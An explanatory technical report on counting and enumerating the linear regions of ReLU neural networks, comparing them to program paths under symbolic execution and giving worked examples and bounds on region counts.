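# Linear regions of neural networks and the paths of a program: how many there are, and whether they can be enumerated

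## What is a linear region of a neural network?

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants. It takes a list of input values (for a 28 by 28 pixel image, 784 brightness values) and computes an output in a series of steps called layers. In many networks, the only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many parts, called linear regions, and on each one the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

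Researchers have counted linear regions since 2014, mostly as a measure of how complicated a function a network can express. Each setting of the network's units to on or off picks out one region, much as each sequence of branch outcomes picks out one path through a program. A list of all the regions, with the formula that holds on each, would fully describe what the network computes. But counting or listing the regions requires a definition of a region, and Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six in common use, no two of them equivalent.

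### Layers and ReLUs

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit (also called a neuron) in the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's preactivation. For a layer with incoming list h, the preactivations are Wh + b, where the matrix W holds the weights, one row per unit, and b is the list of biases. Training adjusts W and b in every layer.

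After the affine step, each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) applies max(0, ·) to every preactivation separately. Without this, there would be no point in having more than one layer, because composing two affine maps gives another affine map: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). The output layer usually has only the affine step.

The graph of the ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Sums and compositions of continuous functions with finitely many affine pieces are also continuous with finitely many affine pieces, so the whole network computes such a function. These functions are usually called continuous piecewise-linear, although "piecewise-affine" would be stricter. Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that for every continuous piecewise-linear function of n inputs, some ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ hidden layers computes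 it exactly (recounted in Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022, *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*). Many different networks compute the same function, which will matter for the definitions.

This report refers repeatedly to a small network that Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained to memorise labels for random points in the plane, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. It has 2 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each, 96 units in all. Its first layer has 64 weights and 32 biases.

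### Activation patterns

For a given input, a unit is on if its preactivation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of the input is the list of these states for all units, with 1 for on and 0 for off. In the 96-unit network, a pattern is a string of 96 digits. There are 2⁹⁶ such strings, about 8 × 10²⁸, though a given string may not be the pattern of any input.

Once the pattern is fixed, the nonlinearity is gone. A ReLU that is on passes its preactivation through, which is the same as multiplying by 1, and a ReLU that is off multiplies by 0. So one can replace the ReLUs of a layer by a diagonal matrix D with the layer's ones and zeros on its diagonal. For a network with two hidden layers this gives

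f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives Mx + c, where M = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃. Inputs with the same pattern have the same D₁ and D₂, so they have the same M and c and therefore the same affine formula. The same argument holds for networks with more hidden layers, but the products are longer.

The set of all inputs that share one pattern is an activation region, and it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick prove this layer by layer. A unit in the first hidden layer is on when w·x + b > 0 and off when w·x + b ≤ 0, and each condition defines a half-space. Among inputs that share the same states in the first few layers, the next layer's preactivations are affine functions of the input, by the matrix argument above, so each unit in that layer adds one more half-space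 condition. An activation region is therefore an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which makes it a convex polyhedron, possibly with some faces missing because of the strict inequalities. Hanin and Rolnick point out that the same argument works for any piecewise-linear activation function.

### An example by hand

Stargalla and colleagues give a network that is small enough to work out completely. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units, one output, and no biases. Its weight matrices, row by row, are:

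- first hidden layer: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)
- second hidden layer: (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- output: (1, −1, 1)

We number the units 1 to 6. Units 1, 2 and 3 have preactivations x, y and −y. Unit 4 combines their outputs with weights −1, 1 and −1, unit 5 copies the output of unit 2, and unit 6 copies the output of unit 3.

In the pattern 110110, units 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on and units 3 and 6 are off. The first three digits, for the first hidden layer, require x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. The layer then outputs (x, y, 0), so the preactivations in the second hidden layer are (−x + y, y, 0). The last three digits require −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Together, the conditions reduce to x > 0 and y > x, which describe a wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal. On this wedge the output is (y − x) − y + 0 = −x. The matrix product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ equals (−1, 0), which also gives −x when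 applied to (x, y). As a check, the input (1, 3) lies in the wedge, and the network's output there is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1.

Repeating this for every pattern shows that the network computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). Only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur for any input. For instance, no input turns on both units 2 and 3, because y and −y would both have to be positive.

| Pattern | Inputs | Output | Shape |
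|---|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 | quadrant |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 | half-line |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y | quadrant |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y | quadrant |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 | half-line |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y | wedge |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x | wedge |

### Bent hyperplanes

The borders between activation regions lie where some unit's preactivation is zero. For a unit in the first hidden layer, these points form a hyperplane, which is a straight line when the input is two-dimensional. For a unit in a later layer, the preactivation is affine only within each activation region of the earlier layers, so its zero set is flat inside each of those regions but can bend where it crosses from one region to another.

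Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, explain the tilt. When the input crosses the border of a unit in an earlier layer, that unit's output starts or stops contributing to the sums in later layers, which changes their slopes. The sums do not jump, so the flat parts of a later unit's border join into a "bent hyperplane". Rolnick and Körding prove that it bends exactly where it meets the border of a unit in an earlier layer. They assume that neighbouring activation regions have different linear functions, and they exclude a set of networks of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights hit with probability 0. When the borders of two units in the same layer cross, neither bends. If exactly one of two crossing borders bends where they cross, it belongs to the unit in the later layer. The output layer has no ReLU, so it adds no borders, as *Toric geometry of ReLU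 neural networks* (2025) notes.

Unit 4 in the example shows the effect. Its preactivation simplifies to y − max(0, x). From the left, its border follows the horizontal axis to the origin. There it meets the line x = 0, the border of unit 1, and turns upward to follow the diagonal y = x.

A border that bends can pass through more regions than a straight one can. In a drawing in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), three borders make 7 regions and a fourth cuts 6 of them in two, for a total of 13. Four straight lines in the plane make at most 11.

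Units 5 and 6 in the example are degenerate. The preactivation of unit 5 is max(0, y), which is zero on the entire lower half of the plane, so its "border" is a half-plane instead of a line. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) describes cases of this kind, and *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) states that they have probability zero. They come from exact coincidences, here the zero biases. In this example, the number of activation regions depends on how zero is classified. Hanin and Rolnick require a strictly positive preactivation for "on" and a strictly negative one for "off". Under that rule this network has no activation regions, since at every input the preactivation of unit 5 or unit 6 is exactly zero. Stargalla and colleagues count zero as off and get seven.

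### Six definitions, and four different counts

These are the six definitions in plain words, with the number of regions each gives for the example. A set is full-dimensional if it contains a ball, however small, so a wedge in the plane is full-dimensional but a half-line is not.

| Symbol | Name | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | activation region | all inputs that share one activation pattern | 7 |
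| R₂ | proper activation region | an activation region that is full-dimensional | 5 |
| R₃ | convex region | one polyhedron in the smallest possible division of input space into convex polyhedra, fitted face to face, with a single affine function on each | 4 |
| R₄ | open connected region | a largest connected open set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| R₅ | closed connected region | a largest connected closed set, full-dimensional, on which the function is affine | 3 |
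| R₆ | affine region | a largest full-dimensional set, connected or not, on which the function is affine | 3 |

For every network, R₆ ≤ R₅ ≤ R₄ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁. The count falls from seven to five when the two half-lines are excluded. Three of the five regions have the formula −y, and together they fill everything below the border of unit 4, an angle of 225 degrees. This set is too wide to be convex, so a division into convex pieces has to cut it once, which gives four pieces in all. The cut can run straight down from the origin or at a range of slants, so the number four is well defined but the four regions are not unique. If regions don't have to be convex, the cut is unnecessary and there are three regions, one for each of the formulas 0, −y and −x.

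The last three definitions agree here but not always. Stargalla and colleagues exhibit a function of two variables with R₄ = 9, R₅ = 8 and R₆ = 7. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) gives another that needs 10 convex pieces, 8 connected ones, or 7 if the pieces may be disconnected, and adding shifted copies of it makes the gaps arbitrarily large. However, the number of distinct affine functions limits the gaps. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, shows that a function of d variables built from n distinct affine functions has at most on the order of n^(d+1) pieces, and that some functions come close to this. The bound is a meaningful constraint for two inputs but almost useless for 784, where the exponent is 785.

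More basically, the table's activation regions and proper activation regions depend on how the network is wired, while the other four definitions depend only on the function it computes. A simple example is the identity x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which Chen and colleagues use in their proofs. Read as a network with one input and two ReLUs, the right-hand side has three activation regions: the positive numbers, the negative numbers, and zero by itself, where both units are off. The function is x, which has one linear region however it is computed.

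### Trouble with closed sets

Whether a region includes its edge can change its shape. The two 2014 papers that started the subject already differed on this: by the classification of Stargalla and colleagues, Pascanu and colleagues used open connected regions and Montúfar and colleagues used closed ones. In the worked example, the function is 0 on the quadrant x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0. It is also 0 along the positive horizontal axis, because −y is 0 there. That half-line touches the quadrant at the origin, so the closed connected region for the formula 0 is the quadrant plus the half-line, which runs through the middle of the −y region. The closed connected region for −x also includes an extra line, down the diagonal to the lower left, which, unlike the first, doesn't follow a border between activation regions.

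Chen and colleagues took the smallest possible family of closed connected pieces and stated as a lemma that a point shared by two pieces is never in the interior of either. They overlooked the whiskers. The point (1, 0) in the example is a counterexample because it lies on the whisker of the zero region and in the interior of the region for −y.

Zanotti, who found the mistake, used a function in which a whisker has a larger effect, min(y, max(−1, −x), max(3 − 2x, −x)). Where y is small, the value is y. Everywhere else the formula depends only on x, and from left to right it is −x up to x = 1, then −1 up to x = 2, then 3 − 2x up to x = 3, and then −x again. With open connected regions there are five, since the two −x parts are separate. But y equals −x on the segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3), which lies inside the part where the value is y. With closed connected regions there are only four,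 because this segment joins the two −x parts into one region. The lemma is true for open connected regions and false for closed ones.

Zanotti's correction also contained a slip. According to one of its lemmas, if a family of open connected pieces is as small as possible, then none of its pieces can be enlarged. Stargalla and colleagues give the plane minus a single point as a counterexample. For a function that is affine everywhere, this one piece is open, connected and sufficient, but it can be enlarged by adding the missing point.

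Wang's *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* has the same difficulty. It presents an algorithm that it says "precisely tracks (hence counts) all the linear regions", which it defines as closed connected regions. The algorithm glues activation regions together, including their boundaries, when they touch and have the same affine function. Gluing whole activation regions cannot produce a whisker that cuts across the middle of one, so the output is not the set of regions that the definition describes. Stargalla and colleagues propose gluing two full-dimensional regions only if they share a face one dimension lower than the input space, so that the algorithm counts open connected regions instead. They regard all of these errors as small and mostly fixable by switching definitions, which seems fair.

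From here on, an "activation region" is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern, and a "linear region" is a maximal connected open set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. Published counts of activation regions, including Hanin and Rolnick's, often leave out the thin ones. For networks with random weights, activation regions and linear regions nearly coincide. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, outside a set of weights of measure zero, two activation regions have different gradients, and so different affine functions, as long as each has at least one unit on in every layer. Where some hidden layer is entirely off, the input no longer affects the output, so the network is constant and neighbouring regions of this kind can merge into one linear region.

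## In what sense is a linear region a program path?

The comparison between regions and paths comes from symbolic execution, a software testing method from the 1970s. Symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol that stands for any input, rather than on one particular input as an ordinary test does, and tracks which inputs would take which branch. A ReLU network can be translated into a very simple program, and symbolic execution of that program yields the network's activation regions and the formula the network computes on each.

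### Program paths and symbolic execution

Suppose a shop uses this program to compute what a customer pays for an order of price p:

```
if p > 100 then p ← p − 20
if p < 50 then p ← p + 5
return p
```

A program path is one complete sequence of branch outcomes in a run. For example, a program might use one if-statement to give orders over 100 a discount of 20, and another to add a delivery charge of 5 to orders under 50. Two if-statements allow four such sequences, which are the program's syntactic paths.

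Symbolic execution starts with p set to the symbol α. The condition in the first line can be true or false, so the execution splits in two. In the copy where α > 100, p becomes α − 20, and the second line tests whether α − 20 < 50. That would require α < 70, which contradicts α > 100, so the test fails and this copy doesn't split. The other copy splits again.

| Discount? | Delivery charge? | Path condition | Result |
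|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | α > 100 and α < 70 | none |
| yes | no | α > 100 | α − 20 |
| no | yes | α < 50 | α + 5 |
| no | no | 50 ≤ α ≤ 100 | α |

The path condition is the set of constraints that an input must satisfy to follow the path. A path is feasible if at least one input satisfies its condition, so three of the four paths are feasible.

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) sets out the general procedure. The path condition starts as "true". At each if-statement, the executor checks whether the path condition already settles the outcome. If it does, execution continues along that branch with the condition unchanged. Otherwise, execution forks, and each copy adds its outcome to its own path condition. The forks form a tree with one leaf per completed path. King points out that at least one real input leads to each leaf, and that no input satisfies the conditions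 of two leaves. One symbolic run therefore covers a whole class of ordinary tests, and the programmer can compare its result with the program's intended behavior. For a binary search through an array of five elements, King's system, EFFIGY, found eleven leaves.

Boyer, Elspas and Levitt presented a similar system, called SELECT, at the same 1975 conference as an early paper of King's, according to Gurfinkel's lecture slides *Symbolic Execution* (2020). But the method took about thirty years to become practical, according to the review *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*. One difficulty is path explosion, which means that the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the number of branches in the code. Some of these paths are infeasible, which reduces the problem a little. In the review's experiments on medium-sized applications, often fewer than 20% of the branches that depended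 on the input could go both ways.

### Turning a network into a program

*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) translates a ReLU network into code with three rules. Consecutive layers become consecutive blocks of code. The affine step of each layer becomes an assignment. Each ReLU becomes an if-statement that replaces a number with zero if it is not positive.

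A single if-statement for a layer of n units could list all 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, with a separate assignment for each. Schlüter and Nolte instead give every unit its own two-way if-statement. This makes the code exponentially shorter but leaves the number of paths unchanged, since n two-way branches in a row still allow 2ⁿ sequences of outcomes.

Their example has two inputs, which we can call a and b, a hidden layer of four units, a hidden layer of three units, and one output. With the variables renamed for readability, the whole network is this program:

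```
(x1, x2, x3, x4) ← (a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b)
if x1 ≤ 0 then x1 ← 0
if x2 ≤ 0 then x2 ← 0
if x3 ≤ 0 then x3 ← 0
if x4 ≤ 0 then x4 ← 0
(y1, y2, y3) ← (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2, x1 − 6, x4 − 6)
if y1 ≤ 0 then y1 ← 0
if y2 ≤ 0 then y2 ← 0
if y3 ≤ 0 then y3 ← 0
return −y1 + 3·y2 + 3·y3
```

The seven if-statements allow 2⁷ = 128 syntactic paths. Each path can be written as a string of seven digits, with a 0 where the program replaces a number with zero and a 1 where it leaves the number alone. This string is the activation pattern from the previous section.

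### One path in full

On the input a = 4, b = 3, the first assignment gives x = (10, −2, −10, 2), and the program sets x2 and x3 to zero. The second assignment gives y = (10, 4, −4), and the program sets y3 to zero. The output is −10 + 3·4 + 0 = 2, and the pattern is 1001110.

Now follow the same path with a and b left as symbols. The first four branches contribute the conditions

a + 2b > 0, a − 2b ≤ 0, −a − 2b ≤ 0, −a + 2b > 0.

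After them, x = (a + 2b, 0, 0, −a + 2b). These add up to 4b, so the second assignment gives y = (4b − 2, a + 2b − 6, −a + 2b − 6), and the last three branches contribute

4b − 2 > 0, a + 2b − 6 > 0, −a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0.

Since y3 becomes zero, the output is −(4b − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6) = 3a + 2b − 16. At (4, 3) that is 12 + 6 − 16 = 2, as before.

Four of the seven conditions are redundant. For example, a + 2b > 6 and −a + 2b > 0 add up to 4b > 6, which implies 4b − 2 > 0. The other three conditions are a + 2b > 6, −a + 2b > 0 and −a + 2b ≤ 6. The inputs that satisfy them form a half-infinite strip between two parallel lines, cut off at one end by a third.

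In an ordinary program, the symbolic value of a variable can grow into an unwieldy expression. Here every assignment is affine, so the executor stores only a matrix and a list of constants. At the end of this path, the matrix is (3, 2) and the only constant is −16.

In the second layer, one line of code can also test different conditions on different paths. On this path, the line that checks y1 tests whether 4b − 2 ≤ 0. If units 1 and 2 are on and units 3 and 4 are off, the sum of the x's is 2a instead of 4b, so the same line tests whether 2a − 2 ≤ 0.

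### From 128 paths to 10 linear regions

Most of the 128 paths are infeasible. Units 1 and 3 cannot both be on, because their preactivations are a + 2b and −(a + 2b). The same holds for units 2 and 4. These two exclusions remove 56 paths. Unit 6 has preactivation x1 − 6, so it can be on only when x1 exceeds 6, and then units 1 and 5 must also be on. After the remaining cases are checked, 24 feasible paths are left.

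Eleven of the 24 activation patterns occur only on the lines a = 2b and a = −2b, where two first-layer preactivations are zero. Their regions are segments, half-lines and a single point. The regions of the other 13 patterns have positive area and correspond to the 13 leaves of the tree that Schlüter and Nolte print for this network after removing infeasible paths. The tree first tests whether a + 2b ≥ 0 and a − 2b ≥ 0. These two tests determine the states of all four first-layer units, except on the two lines, whose points the tree assigns to a neighbouring leaf.

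The two lines cut the plane into four wedges, one per row of the following table. The columns give the states of units 5, 6 and 7, and a dash marks a combination that no input produces.

| Wedge | Units 1–4 | 000 | 100 | 110 | 101 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1100 | 0 | −2a + 2 | a + 6b − 16 | – | – |
| top | 1001 | 0 | −4b + 2 | 3a + 2b − 16 | −3a + 2b − 16 | 8b − 34 |
| left | 0011 | 0 | 2a + 2 | – | −a + 6b − 16 | – |
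| bottom | 0110 | 0 | 4b + 2 | – | – | – |

The four zero formulas belong to one linear region. With the second hidden layer entirely off, the output is zero throughout the rectangle where a lies between −1 and 1 and b between −½ and ½, whichever wedge the input is in. The other nine formulas are all different. So the network has 128 syntactic paths, 24 feasible ones, 13 with positive area, and 10 linear regions.

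### The tree as a data structure

Schlüter and Nolte call such a tree a Typed Affine Decision Structure, or TADS. Each inner node holds a linear inequality in the inputs and has two successors, one for when the inequality holds and one for when it doesn't. Each leaf holds an affine function. "Typed" means that the functions at all the leaves have the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs. To evaluate a TADS, one starts at the root, checks the inequality at each node to choose the next one, and applies the function at the leaf to the input.

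The equivalence theorem states that if symbolic execution of a network N produces the TADS T, then N(x) = T(x) for every input x. This holds because each step of the execution only replaces expressions with equal ones, and the branches together cover every input. The tree therefore represents the network exactly, whereas many explanation methods fit a simplified model around a single input. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. King warned that a formula simplified by algebra can give a different value from the original program on a computer that rounds its numbers, and this applies to networks too.

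*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) describes how to shrink these structures. A test is vacuous if earlier tests on the same path already imply its answer, and the program can skip it. Nodes that compute the same function can also be merged, which turns the tree into a graph with shared branches. But the TADS for a given function do not all reduce to one standard form, so one cannot tell whether two networks compute the same function by checking whether their TADS look the same.

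One can compare two networks by attaching a copy of the second network's tree to every leaf of the first's and, at each new leaf, taking the difference of the two affine functions. Each path through the combined tree is one path of the first network followed by one path of the second. If the difference is zero on every feasible path, the networks compute the same function. Otherwise, the nonzero leaves show exactly where they differ and by how much. In the worst case, the amount of computation is exponential in the size of the networks.

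This limits the whole method. Schlüter and Nolte say that most networks of interest have at least 100 units, and they consider it infeasible to describe every region exactly at that size. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) also consider it infeasible to fully explain even medium-sized networks.

### Earlier and parallel translations

The translation predates Schlüter and Nolte's work. By their account, Gopinath and colleagues turned a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, into an imperative program in 2018 and analysed it with concolic execution. This variant of symbolic execution runs a program on an actual input, records the path condition, and then changes one of the recorded conditions to find an input that takes a different path. Gopinath and colleagues used it to find pixels that matter to the network's decision,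 and adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies. In 2021, Usman and colleagues translated networks into Java so that they could use existing Java analysis tools to generate tests and, again, to find adversarial examples.

The path condition is useful for finding misclassified inputs because the network is affine on the whole region around a given image, so one can search that region by solving linear inequalities. Both groups also held many input values fixed, which reduces the number of paths.

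In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (dynamic symbolic execution), published in 2022, Böing, Howar and colleagues tried to list all the feasible paths. Their smaller network had 19 ReLUs and therefore 2¹⁹ = 524,288 syntactic paths. Listing every path before checking any for feasibility had not finished after five days. Checking after each layer, which ruled out all continuations of an infeasible beginning at once, took 5 hours, or 50 minutes in parallel on a server with 72 processors. A second network, with 38 ReLUs, took 15 hours in parallel.

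The same list can be used to check many properties. Once Böing and colleagues had it for the larger network, checking a property on every path took under five and a half minutes. The solver MathSAT needed 43 minutes to check the same property on the whole network at once. At those speeds, checking about 24 properties saves enough time to make up for the 15 hours spent making the list.

They also report that only about 1% of the patterns in their tests were feasible. This figure probably describes the smaller network, because 1% of the patterns for 38 ReLUs would be about 2.7 billion paths, and listing them in 15 hours would require finding about 50,000 per second.

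### What corresponds to what

For networks translated in this way, the correspondence is as follows.

| Program | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| if-statement | ReLU |
| sequence of branch outcomes | string of on and off states |
| path condition | list of linear inequalities, one per unit |
| feasible path | activation pattern that some input produces |
| set of inputs that follow a path | activation region |
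| symbolic result of a path | affine formula on the region |

The match is exact. *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* defines a feasible path as a sequence of true and false values, which is also what an activation pattern is. King observed that no input satisfies the conditions of two different leaves, which for a network means that activation regions do not overlap.

However, a linear region can contain several paths. In the example, inputs in the zero rectangle follow nine of the 24 feasible paths, four of which cover a positive area and five of which cover none. "One path per linear region" is therefore not true in general, but it is a good approximation for networks with random weights, where the two kinds of region nearly coincide.

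### Where the analogy breaks

The network's program has no loops, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ paths, and they all pass through the same n tests in the same order. By contrast, King's example of a program with a loop raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication. It has a separate path for every possible value of y, so its tree is infinite. King thought most programs had infinite trees. A branch in an ordinary program can lead to entirely different code, while a branch in a network only decides whether one number becomes zero, and everything after it runs regardless.

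Feasibility is also much easier to decide for a network. Its path condition is a list of linear inequalities in real numbers, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether such a list has a solution. In King's small language, a path condition is a list of polynomial inequalities in whole numbers, and a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a list has a solution.

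Stargalla and colleagues give a procedure for checking whether a pattern is feasible that accounts for "on" being a strict inequality. They multiply out the matrices for the given pattern to write every unit's preactivation as an affine function of the input. They then relax the strict inequalities, requiring preactivations to be at least zero for units that are on and at most zero for units that are off. If no input satisfies these conditions, the pattern is infeasible. Otherwise, for each unit that should be on, they compute the largest value its preactivation reaches among the inputs that do. If any of these maxima is zero, the pattern is infeasible. Otherwise it is feasible, because averaging the points that make each preactivation positive gives a point where they are all positive.

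The pattern 1011000 in the seven-unit network shows why relaxing the inequalities isn't enough. It requires units 1 and 3 to be on together, which is impossible, but the relaxed conditions still have solutions, which form the segment from (0, 0) to (−1, ½). The second step rules out the pattern because a + 2b is zero everywhere on that segment, so unit 1 never turns on there.

Neural networks share this advantage with any program restricted to affine assignments and linear comparisons of real numbers, including the shop's program. But it gives a quick answer about only one path at a time, which doesn't help much when there are 2⁹⁶ paths to check, as in the 96-unit network from the previous section.

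Another difference is that the shop program's output jumps at the border between two paths, while a network's output never does. An order of exactly 100 costs 100 in the shop, and an order of 101 costs 81. At the border between two neighbouring regions of a network, some unit's preactivation is zero, and the unit outputs zero whether the program counts it as on or off. If only one unit changes state there, the two regions' formulas can differ only by a multiple of its preactivation. In the top wedge, for example, the formulas 8b − 34 and 3a + 2b − 16 differ by −3a + 6b − 18, which is 3 times the preactivation of unit 7. Because the output is continuous, the tree can also send points on the lines a = 2b and a = −2b to either neighbour without changing any output.

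A TADS doesn't have this restriction. Schlüter and colleagues give the example of a function that is 1 where x and y differ by at least 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, which a TADS can represent but a ReLU network cannot. They need such functions for networks used as classifiers, where a final step picks the class with the largest output, so the result jumps between classes even though the outputs are continuous. These jumps can occur inside a linear region. If the sign of the seven-unit network's output decided between two classes, part of the boundary between them would lie on the line 3a + 2b = 16, which runs through the middle of the half-strip computed above.

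The most important difference for understanding a network is probably where the conditions come from. Someone decided that orders over 100 should get a discount, so the condition p > 100 has a meaning, and a tester can look at the result α − 20 and say whether it is right. Most branches in real software express a condition that a programmer chose, though not all are so easy to read. A trained network's weights and thresholds come from an optimisation that adjusts them all together to fit the data. Its path conditions require certain weighted sums of the inputs to be positive and others not to be. There is usually no prior expectation of what the formula on a given region should be, so there is nothing to check each path's result against, as King's method did with the programmer's expectations.

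Finally, paths depend on how a network is built, just as activation regions do. Suppose we add an eighth unit, with preactivation a, to the first hidden layer of the example and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The network still computes the same function, so it still has 10 linear regions. But the program now has another if-statement and 256 syntactic paths, and the line a = 0 cuts five of the 13 activation regions with positive area in two, for a total of 18. Similarly, adding a branch whose result is never used gives an ordinary program more paths without changing its output.

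## How many regions can a network have?

The 96-unit network has 2⁹⁶ syntactic paths, but it cannot have nearly that many regions, because it has only two inputs and 96 borders in a plane don't cross often enough. The maximum number of regions depends on the number of inputs and the number of units in each layer. An exact formula is known for networks with one hidden layer, but apart from a few special cases, only bounds are known for deeper ones. Constructing a network with many regions gives a lower bound on the maximum, while an upper bound holds for every setting of the weights.

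### One hidden layer

Every border in a one-layer network is a complete hyperplane. The maximum number of regions is therefore the most pieces that m hyperplanes can divide a d-dimensional space into, where m is the number of units and d is the number of inputs.

The number of regions is largest when the hyperplanes are in general position. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2022) defines this to mean that any k ≤ d of them meet in a flat set of dimension d − k, and that more than d of them never share a point. In the plane, no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Hyperplanes drawn at random satisfy this with probability 1.

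Let r(m, d) be the number of pieces, and suppose that m − 1 hyperplanes are already in place. The next one crosses all of them, and the crossings divide it in the same way that m − 1 hyperplanes divide a space of d − 1 dimensions. It therefore consists of r(m − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part runs through one existing region and splits it in two, so

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and m points divide a line into m + 1 intervals. Every other entry in this table is the sum of the entry directly above it and that entry's left-hand neighbour.

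| Hyperplanes | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 |

Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1), where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. The solution is therefore

r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that no arrangement of m hyperplanes has more regions than this, and that only arrangements in general position reach this maximum. In the plane, the maximum is one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. A single layer of 96 units with two inputs can thus have 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions. These are linear regions as well as activation regions, since crossing a unit's border changes the slope of the output unless the unit's outgoing weights are all zero.

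If there are no more units than inputs (m ≤ d), the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so it equals 2^m. Each new hyperplane then cuts every existing region, and every activation pattern occurs. If there are many more units than inputs, the last term dominates and the count is approximately m^d/d!, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. For 96 units and two inputs, this approximation gives 4,608 regions. The same 96 units can make about 1.3 × 10¹³ regions with 10 inputs, and all 2⁹⁶ with 96 or more.

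### Folding a line

Depth can raise the count much faster than width can when there are few inputs. The easiest case to follow has one input x between 0 and 1, and two units per layer that together compute

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

This function rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Suppose the next layer applies t again. Its input, t(x), covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 once while rising and once while falling, so the graph of t(t(x)) has two peaks and four straight pieces. A third layer gives eight pieces, and L layers give 2^L. The resulting sawtooth is best known from Matus Telgarsky's 2015 work on the benefits of depth.

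For example, the first layer sends the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the second layer sends all four of these to 0.4. The network therefore gives the same output for all four inputs, and if a later layer has a kink at 0.4, the whole network has a kink at each of the four. Ten such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21.

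More units per layer give more teeth. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four units whose output zigzags between 0 and 1 four times, with teeth of unequal width, so L such layers give 4^L pieces. In general, n units per layer give n^L pieces.

### Folding a space

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) extended this to any number of inputs. It describes a layer as folding its input space. For instance, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane along both axes, so that all four quadrants land on top of one another. A border that a later layer creates in the folded space appears in every part of the input space that the earlier layers folded together, just as a cut through folded paper appears in several places when the paper is unfolded.

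Their construction divides the units of each layer into n₀ groups of equal size, one group per input coordinate, and ignores any units left over. A group of p units computes

max(0, x), max(0, 2(x − 1)), max(0, 2(x − 2)), …, max(0, 2(x − (p − 1)))

for its coordinate x, and the network combines these with alternating signs. The sum has slope 1 between 0 and 1, slope −1 between 1 and 2, and so on, so it maps each of the p intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1. (The main text of the paper has 2x − 1, 2x − 2 and so on inside the brackets, which would put the folds at half-integers. The formula above matches the proof.) The alternating sum needs no units of its own because it is affine, and the next layer's weights can absorb it. They can also stretch the result so that it covers the next layer's folds.

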